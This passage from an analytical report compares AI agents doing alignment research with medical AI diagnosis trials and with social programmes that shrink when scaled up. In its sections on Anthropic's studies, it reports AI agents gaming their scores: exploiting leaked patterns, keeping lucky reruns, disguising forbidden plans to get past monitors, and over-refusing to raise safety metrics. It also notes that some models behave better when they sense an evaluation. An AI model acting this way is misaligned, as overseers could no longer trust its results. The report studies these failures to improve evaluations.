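The check on general abilities was weaker. It rejected a method only if the drop on a test was too large to be chance, which with 200 or 300 questions meant a drop of about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten winning models, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A drop in one model could be noise, but drops in all ten suggest that the methods do reduce this ability. The current version of the paper added the word "largely" to its claim that the methods preserve general ability.

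Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour in audits. For two failures, the team ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
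| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all of the improvement seen in the audits. Higher-ranked methods had better benchmark scores but did little or no better in the audits. The audits covered four methods for each of two failures, which was too few for the researchers to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed. If this pattern is general, part of the agents' lead over people may also make no difference in an audit.

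### How the agents gamed their scores

In both studies, some agents raised their scores without improving the research. In the April study, agents noticed patterns in the data that gave away the answers. One agent was supposed to train a model to judge whether code worked, but it ran the code instead. Some repeated an experiment many times and kept the luckiest result. Others used small changes in their score to work out hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the test. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks.

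Some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also scored well on harder questions of the same kind, because those questions contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets.

The August team built more defences in advance. Agents submitted a trained model instead of answers, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. Each agent had to pass the monitor's code check and also describe its method in writing before seeing any result. After each run, another monitor read the full record of the agent's work, including its reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious.

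The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In most of the others, an agent imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, since that figure counts only what the monitors caught. The final reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Planting known examples of cheating in the records would show what share the monitors miss. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

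### Larger models and a more capable target

The August team also had agents work on much larger models, this time optimising the Petri score itself. Teams of 12 agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another with 72 billion, trying to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. The average Petri score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger.

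Excessive refusal was again the main shortcut. In the run on the smaller model, the highest-scoring method reached 48 on a 100-point scale, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed the checks scored 22. Without the check on refusals, the reported gain would have been more than twice as large.

In the most ambitious test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This resembles the situation developers will face if they use each generation of AI to align the next. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent closed 65% of the safety gap in the Petri audits, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

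That comparison favours the agent because the early model had already received some alignment training and the agent was optimising for the same audit that produced the scores. Petri was therefore not an independent test here, as it had been for the small models. The audit also covered only ten failures, and Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to alignment overall.

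### Choosing between research proposals

In both studies, people chose the problem, the measure of success and the test data. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Designing evaluations relies on judgment that nobody can score automatically, and critics of automated alignment expect AI's mistakes in such work to go unnoticed.

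*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

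The test measures agreement with experts, who often disagreed with each other, and has no ground truth about which project would have succeeded. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%, barely better than chance, which shows how unreliable a single expert's opinion of a proposal can be. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only ratings that people had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about, and to 77% when they also required the proposals' ratings to differ by at least two points. The 77% human figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases, which makes the best model's 60% less impressive.

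With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten points either way. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's result is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 did better, scoring 69%, on a set of 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals address the same question, models may give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

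Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, it is hard to say whether any model judges proposals better than another.

Critics of the test objected that neither side had enough time. One calculated that the human raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. Another pointed out that the researchers had discussed their ratings, while the models worked alone. One of the test's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked with each other. Fable 5 improved with more time to reason, although other models did not. The test's conditions may therefore explain part of the gap, and a trial that gave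 both sides a day per proposal could produce a different result.

### Designing evaluations and doing a researcher's job

METR tested a task closer to the bottleneck that Wen and colleagues describe. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored them. METR's staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, as measured by how long a task takes a person.

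The result of zero would be easier to interpret if we knew how many designs the staff judged and how often they would find a colleague's design useful. If they had judged 20, for example, a true success rate of up to about 14% would still be consistent with finding none useful. Good evaluations are also hard for people to design. Even so, the result doesn't support the hope that agents can soon choose their own measures of success. In the two Anthropic studies, whether the agents' work was worth anything depended on those measures.

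Evidence from ordinary research work supports the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff judge the results by the standards they apply to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026), published the following month, tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

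Kelly Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade, whereas Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and handle the complexity of a real job. Epoch's tasks also lack the automatic score that guided the agents in the Anthropic studies, so a model can't keep trying until its score rises. It has to recognise for itself when its work is not good enough.

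Using AI as the judge can also distort comparisons between human and AI research. In the August study, Chen and colleagues used three Claude models to rate how novel the human and agent ideas were. When the agents had to submit novel methods, their winning ideas received novelty scores of 64 for the work on sycophancy and 66 for the work on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The agents could train a model with an idea only after another Claude model had judged it surprising enough, so high ratings from similar judges were likely. The judges may also have favoured ideas that a Claude model had written. Experts who rated the same ideas without knowing who wrote them could show how much of the difference was real.

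## AI-assisted diagnosis, from trials to routine care

Nobody yet knows whether the training methods that AI agents find will prevent harm in real use. Doctors have faced a similar question about computer-aided diagnosis since the 1990s. They have a large advantage, because they usually learn eventually which patients were ill. Some tools that did well in early tests were much less useful in ordinary care.

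### Marks on mammograms

In breast screening, radiologists examine X-rays (mammograms) of women without symptoms and recall those with suspicious findings for more tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas they may have overlooked. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that early support for CAD came from laboratory studies that tested whether it could mark cancers on selected mammograms.

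Radiologists also did better with CAD on test sets. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer had appeared after a screening that found nothing. With CAD, they recognised the cancer in 42% of readings, up from 32% without it, but they also wanted to recall 24% of the healthy women, up from 17%.

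In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

The first large study of CAD in ordinary practice came out in 2007, nine years after approval. *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health, describes how Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. With CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women and 20% more had a biopsy, without a clear gain in cancer detection. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell by three percentage points. The researchers estimated that each additional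 cancer found with CAD came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies.

The centres in Fenton's study chose whether to adopt CAD, and the seven that did saw only 156 women with cancer while using it, so the estimates were uncertain. A larger follow-up, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms and found a much smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and no change in sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists catch. Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings either way, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. CAD probably did less harm than Fenton's study suggested, but the later studies still showed no benefit.

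CAD may even have led radiologists to miss cancers. Among the 107 who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis, but they cite other evidence that radiologists overlook visible cancers more often when the software has not marked them.

The laboratory results failed to carry over to ordinary screening partly because test sets contain a much higher proportion of cancers. In the experiment with 19 radiologists, a quarter of the women had cancer, compared with about five in 1,000 in ordinary screening. The software made 340 marks and picked out 16 of the cancers, or one for every 21 marks. If it behaved the same way in ordinary screening, it would pick out one cancer for every 1,100 marks, and radiologists who dismiss that many false marks may well dismiss the correct one too.

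*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial, tested whether one radiologist with CAD could match two without it, and its result was more favourable to CAD than Fenton's. The American studies had tested whether CAD made radiologists more accurate, whereas this one tested whether it could save a radiologist's time without a loss of accuracy.

### Sweden's randomised trial

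The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested modern AI on both questions at once. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI in MASAI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading.

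A computer assigned each examination to AI-supported or standard reading after staff had taken the X-rays, so nobody could choose which group received the difficult cases. Only 172 of 106,106 women declined to take part. The AI failed to process 342 examinations, but the researchers still counted these in the AI group, as intention-to-treat analysis requires. They used tissue samples to determine whether suspected cancers were real.

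| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women, with almost the same number of false recalls. They had instructions to recall women the AI placed in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they used their own judgment and recalled only 38.9% of that group.

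The trial measured the whole procedure, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from each of the marks, the second reading of risky cases and knowing the score. It also took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists, as an outside radiologist noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

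### Cancers that appear between screenings

Finding more cancers at screening is not always good. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Doctors call finding such a cancer overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment the woman didn't need. Doctors can judge how aggressive a cancer looks under a microscope, but they can't be sure what it would have done untreated.

Interval cancers offer indirect evidence. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, usually because the woman has noticed symptoms. They tend to grow fast and have a worse outlook. Farber, Houssami and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology*, propose comparing the change in interval cancers with the change in cancers found at screening:

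| Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | Fewer | Earlier detection of dangerous cancers |
| More | No change or more | Overdiagnosis, or earlier detection of slow-growing cancers |
| Fewer | Fewer | Less overdiagnosis, and better detection of dangerous cancers |
| Fewer | More | More missed cancers |

Suppose a new method finds 20 more cancers at screening. The number of interval cancers will fall by 20 if all of them would have caused symptoms before the next screening, but it won't change if all of them are harmless.

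In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, and the women in that group had 11 fewer interval cancers. At face value, about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. The rest may include harmless cancers as well as dangerous ones that the next screening would have found. Later screening rounds could help distinguish the two, because finding dangerous cancers earlier should leave fewer to find in those rounds.

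Even the difference of 11 interval cancers could be due to chance. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rate of interval cancer with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by 20% or more, and it did show this. But the news site ecancer reported in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, which the trial did not establish. By the usual standards, detecting a reduction of that size would take more than half a million women in each group.

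The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Researchers calculate sensitivity as

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

This formula also counts harmless cancers. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Overdiagnosis alone could therefore have produced 4.6 points of the 6.7-point rise in sensitivity. A safety team that measures the share of known faults its audits catch has the same problem, because it can raise that share by reporting more trivial faults.

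The extra cancers that radiologists found with AI in MASAI were a mix of more and less aggressive types. Among cancers still confined to the milk ducts, they found more of the most aggressive grade (32 with AI, 20 without) but no more of the least aggressive (three in each group). Among cancers that had begun to spread into nearby tissue, however, 33 of the 53 extra cases were the lowest grade. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel says the results suggest a real clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths. MASAI's senior author told Live Science, for *'A second set of eyes'*, that interval cancers are a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. They are certainly a better surrogate than the number of cancers found.

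Interval cancers are also rare enough for a poor comparison group to hide an effect. *Interval breast cancer rates for tomosynthesis vs mammography population screening* (Libesman, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies of tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles. Tomosynthesis found 42% more cancers than mammography, but interval cancers fell by only 2.9 per 10,000 screenings, which could have been due to chance. When the researchers left out studies whose comparison groups came from another period or region, the drop was 5.5 per 10,000 and statistically significant. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, but it suggests that comparing this year's audits with last year's could hide a real gain or create a false one.

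### Warnings that people overrule

An AI that can spot dangerous cancers prevents harm only if somebody acts on its warnings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 British women to test replacing the second reader with Google's AI. Pairs of human arbitrators settled the cases that needed a joint decision, as they do in the clinic. The researchers knew from 39 months of follow-up which women later developed cancer.

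| | Two people | A person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers flagged after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI doubled the share of interval cancers flagged. Arbitration removed most of that advantage, but many more healthy women would have been recalled without arbitration. Some of the AI's warnings were also right by luck. The arbitrators dismissed 84 AI-flagged cancers whose location the researchers knew, and the AI had failed to locate 36 of them correctly.

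Arbitration also used up some of the time the AI saved. The number of readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. If each arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the AI saved about 40% of reading time.

A better model doesn't necessarily help with the most dangerous cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figures were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A developer that tested the update only on cancers radiologists had found would have seen clear progress, although the model was no better at finding the ones they had missed.

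MASAI's 29% gain in cancer detection is not typical. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million screenings and found that programmes with AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.01), with no significant change in recalls. The same accuracy with less work would still be useful to most programmes. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's software and the way its radiologists used it may explain its larger gain.

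### Colonoscopy and doctors' unaided skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark them on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review, describes two randomised trials. AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients in one, and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058 patients in the other.

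In the smaller trial, the extra adenomas were mostly less than a centimetre across. Small adenomas are less likely than large ones to become cancer, so AI may prevent fewer cancers than these gains suggest. Neither trial followed patients long enough to measure how many cancers AI prevented.

A Polish study raised a different concern, that doctors may come to rely on AI and become worse at searching without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their four centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

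Sánchez calls this an early signal because the study was observational and other things, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods. Suppose 40% of patients in the first period were at high risk, and adenomas were found in 45% of them and 17% of the rest. The high-risk share would have to fall to about 19% to explain the whole drop. That would be a large shift in a few months, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But a smaller shift, together with seasonal changes or chance, could still explain much of the drop.

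If the drop is real, the doctors may have paid less attention when the AI was off, or worked differently for organisational reasons, rather than lost skill. Such habits might be easier to reverse. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts. A stronger study would randomly choose which doctors start using AI, then test both groups without it on the same recordings.

The balance also depends on how often AI is available. Suppose the detection rate rises by nine points when doctors use AI, as in the less favourable trial, and falls by six points when they don't. Overall detection still rises as long as they use AI in more than 40% of colonoscopies. But a loss of skill would inflate the uplift in later trials, as it might in trials of programmers who have grown used to agents. If doctors with AI find adenomas in 37% of patients, the uplift is about nine points measured against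 their old unaided rate and 15 points measured against their new one.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes software for patient records, sells a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently.

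When researchers finally did so, using 38,455 hospital stays, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one without it, compared with 50% if scores were assigned at random. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, and that the model would catch 22 of them, miss 44 and raise about 160 false alarms.

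Hospital staff had used the model every day without recognising how poor it was. Sánchez points out that they saw one alert at a time, which is not enough to judge a model's accuracy across thousands of patients. A false alarm looks like ordinary caution, and a missed case produces no alert. A safety team that relies on an AI monitor has the same problem unless somebody regularly checks a sample of the cases the monitor did not flag.

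The validation tested the model by itself, so it does not show whether patients did better or worse in hospitals that used the model. A weak alarm could still help if it caught the few cases staff would otherwise miss. But the validation needed only past records, so hospitals could have run a similar one before switching the alarm on.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers ran Google's mammogram AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British screening sites without letting it influence anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to adjust the score at which the AI recommends a recall, and they found this out before any patient depended on the result.

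### What safety research can copy

A safety team could easily adopt some of the practices that made MASAI credible. MASAI's researchers named their main outcome in advance and followed the women until they could measure it, even though the early results looked good. They reported false recalls and the severity of the cancers as well as the number of cancers found. The participating radiologists, except for the principal investigator, did not learn the first results until all the women had enrolled, so those results could not affect how they worked.

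Safety teams could also keep a count like the one for interval cancers, recording every serious fault that users or outside researchers discover between an audit that clears a model and the next audit. If AI-assisted audits report 30 faults instead of 20, but just as many serious ones surface later, the extra ten probably mattered little. The team would have to keep outside scrutiny roughly constant, because more people looking will find more faults whatever the quality of the audit.

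The medical successes mostly involve narrow tasks in which the AI marks a spot and the doctor can look at it again. Deciding whether a model has hidden aims is more like diagnosing a complicated illness, where the evidence that AI helps is weaker. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little from using it because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

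Medical trials also have more time and larger samples than audits of AI models. MASAI enrolled its first patient in 2021 and published its main outcome in 2026, and breast cancer did not change in that time. An AI developer would have replaced the models under audit several times over the same period. Developers also release only a few models a year, many of them closely related, whereas MASAI could compare more than 100,000 women.

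A cancer that radiologists miss will usually grow until the woman or her doctor notices it, and a national registry will record it. A model's hidden aim might never show, or might show only when the model has a chance to cause serious harm. Nobody can then calculate how many such aims the auditors missed, so a low count of later faults is weaker evidence for an audit than a low rate of interval cancers is for a screening programme.

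A tumour also looks the same on a mammogram whether or not the woman is in a trial, but some AI models behave better when they detect signs of an evaluation. Copying MASAI's randomised design would not solve this problem, because both groups of auditors would examine the same misleading behaviour.

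## Why pilot results shrink when programmes grow

The results of a sound trial may still not hold when a hundred times as many people use the same method. Researchers usually test a new method on a small scale, with willing participants and staff who care about the result. Governments have expanded many social programmes because of such pilots and then seen the benefits shrink, much as the benefits of mammography software did between test sets and clinics. AI-assisted safety work is now at the pilot stage, with a few studies reporting large gains.

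### The iron law and the voltage effect

The sociologist Peter Rossi summed up two decades of programme evaluation in his "iron law". Conversable Economist's *Peter Rossi's Metallic Laws of Policy Evaluation* quotes his 1987 version, under which evaluations of large social programmes should be expected, on average, to find no effect. Rossi's "stainless steel law" added that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect.

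Rossi called this view "slightly overdrawn" even then. In *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered* (2003), he admitted that he had relied on impressions from his reading and had never counted results. By then he knew of many well-run evaluations that had found worthwhile effects, though he still believed that most found little or none. He also thought that most evaluations came from organisations that lacked the money or skill to do them well, so that there was no credible evidence on whether many programmes worked.

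The economist John List uses a looser term, the voltage effect, after the drop in voltage along a cable. *A Simple Rational Expectations Model of the Voltage Effect* (Al-Ubaydli, Lai and List) defines it as the tendency for a programme's efficacy to change, usually for the worse, as the programme grows. *Will It Scale?* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2024) gives five causes. The first result may have been a fluke. The participants may have been unusually responsive, or the conditions unusually favourable. Wider use may have side effects that a small trial cannot reveal. Or the programme may need something, such as qualified staff, that is cheap in small amounts but expensive in large ones.

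List told UChicago News that scaling is a "weakest link problem", because any one of the five causes can make a programme fail. A programme with an independent 80% chance of avoiding each cause would have only a 33% chance of avoiding all five. Collins, in *John List's The Voltage Effect*, objects that List's general lessons come from his experience and not from experiments. That is a fair criticism of the five causes as a theory, since they don't predict how much any effect will shrink. But researchers have measured several of them separately.

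### Small trials and unpublished failures

Nudges are small changes, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that influence people without paying or forcing them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with trials by two large "nudge units" that work with US federal and local governments. The units shared the results of all their trials, including unpublished ones. The table shows the average increase in the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, along with details from DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper.

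| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People receiving a typical nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The third row helps explain the fourth. A trial that can reliably detect 6.3 points has a standard error of about 2.25 points, so its result is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 4.4 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, such a trial reaches significance about one time in 11. When it does, it shows an average effect of about 5.5 points, nearly four times the true effect. Readers who see only the significant trials will therefore see an exaggerated effect in every one.

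The journals showed signs of this kind of selection. More than four times as many papers had a best result just above the significance threshold as just below it, while the nudge units' results had no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 by inflating the early estimates. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, since academics more often dealt with people face to face while the units mostly sent letters and emails.

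People who know a field mainly through its publications can easily make the same mistake. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of the units' average effect, the median was 4 points, but people who ran nudges professionally forecast 1.95 points.

Even a successful trial may not change what an organisation does afterwards. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) followed up 73 trials in 67 US city departments and found that the departments used the nudge they had tested in later communications after only 27% of the trials.

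### Favourable first sites

Site selection bias is a further problem, which larger samples and full publication would not have prevented. The US company Opower worked with electricity companies to send households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. It ran almost all of these programmes as randomised trials. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied 111 of them, covering 8.6 million households, and tested whether results from the first ten could predict those from the other 101.

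In the first ten trials, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%, but in the next 101 the average was 1.26%. Allcott adjusted for differences between the households, such as whether they had electric heating, but the predictions were still too high, at 1.67% or 1.92% depending on the method. In a nationwide programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

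The trials were accurate, but the early sites were unusually favourable. Electricity companies in environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Companies also tended to start with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to cut. These choices were sensible for a programme with limited capacity, but they meant that the forecast from ten successful replications was still too high. An even earlier experiment, in which researchers hand-delivered notices to about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times larger than those at Opower's first ten sites.

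Selection can also make a programme's effect smaller in the pilot than elsewhere. Allcott points out that an organisation keen enough to test a new programme may already run several similar ones, so one more adds less.

### The same contract with a different employer

Sometimes a different organisation takes over a programme as it grows. In 2009 Kenya's government announced a plan to hire teachers on fixed-term contracts. These cost less than civil service posts, and schools could in theory renew them only for good teachers. Trials in several countries had found that contract teachers improved learning. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 192 schools into three equal groups. The government offered one group a contract teacher, the charity World Vision offered another group one on identical terms, and the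 third group got no extra teacher.

The charity's teachers raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, and the government's by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. These figures are adjusted for the schools' earlier scores, and the p-value for the difference between them was below 0.10 by one method and below 0.05 by another. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, and the difference could easily be chance. The study is therefore good evidence that a programme can lose its effect under a new employer, but weaker than the contrast between 0.18 and 0.02 suggests.

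Bold and colleagues found that the government paid its teachers later and made fewer monitoring visits. The teachers' union also fought the national plan, which may have convinced the government's contract teachers that their jobs did not depend on their performance. The most effective version of the contract combined higher pay with training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teachers, and it raised scores by 0.4 standard deviations. The government did not adopt this version nationally. It hired 18,000 contract teachers four months after the pilot started and a year before the pilot ended.

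Allcott describes a similar case in medicine. Two large trials of an operation on the neck artery admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found that the operation worked, its use nearly doubled, but later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials.

### Twenty-five thousand new teachers

A pilot can also succeed because it needs only a small amount of a scarce resource. From 1985, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned 11,600 young pupils to classes of different sizes. *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions* (Krueger, 1999) found that being in a class of 13 to 17 rather than 22 to 25 raised pupils' scores by four percentile points after a year, and by about one more point in each later year. The result encouraged state governments to act. *Class Size and Student Outcomes* (Chingos,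 2012) reports that at least 24 states have required or subsidised smaller classes.

In 1996, California began reducing class sizes for its youngest pupils from about 30 to 20, at a cost of more than a billion dollars a year. This created 25,000 new teaching posts in two years. Many went to people without experience or full certification, and experienced teachers left poor districts for new posts in richer ones.

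Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, estimated the effects of class size and teacher experience separately. Cutting a class by ten pupils raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations in maths and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience lowered them by 0.10 and 0.07. Pupils who got both a smaller class and a novice teacher therefore gained nothing on average. The harm was mostly temporary, because the share of inexperienced teachers returned almost to its old level within a few years. The estimates are less certain than Tennessee's because California did not randomise its reform and had no statewide tests from before it began.

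A large programme can also have benefits that no pilot would reveal. *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms* found that California's smaller classes produced a large direct gain and an even larger indirect gain, which came from attracting pupils from private schools. Some of the indirect gain may reflect a change in which pupils took the tests.

### Programmes that kept working

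Several programmes still worked after they were expanded. Bold and colleagues cite large campaigns to deworm children, which grew out of a trial in Kenya. Opower's letters reduced electricity use at all 111 sites, by 0.5% to 2.6%. A nudge that changes the behaviour of only 1.4 people in 100 is still good value when it costs almost nothing to send.

A programme that sends letters is easy to expand because the thousandth letter is as good as the first and sending it takes no special skill. AI models are similar, since a developer can run thousands of identical copies. But people still have to choose the copies' tasks and decide whether to trust their results. That work takes skill, so, as with California's teachers, the people added as a programme grows may be less able than those who started it.

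### Which causes apply to AI safety work

There is direct evidence for some of these causes in AI safety work, while others rest on analogy.

| Cause in other fields | Counterpart in AI safety work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small trials and unpublished failures | Small studies of AI assistance, some of which never appear | Evidence that this happens, but not of how much it exaggerates gains |
| Keen first adopters, then a different implementer | Pilots at the company that built the model | Analogy |
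| Most responsive households first | Problems that are easy to score first | Evidence |
| Too few experienced teachers | Too few expert reviewers | Mostly analogy |
| Side effects of wider use | Cheating that spreads between agents | Evidence from programming tasks |
| Expansion before the results are in | Models replaced during a study | Evidence that this happens, but not that gains shrink |

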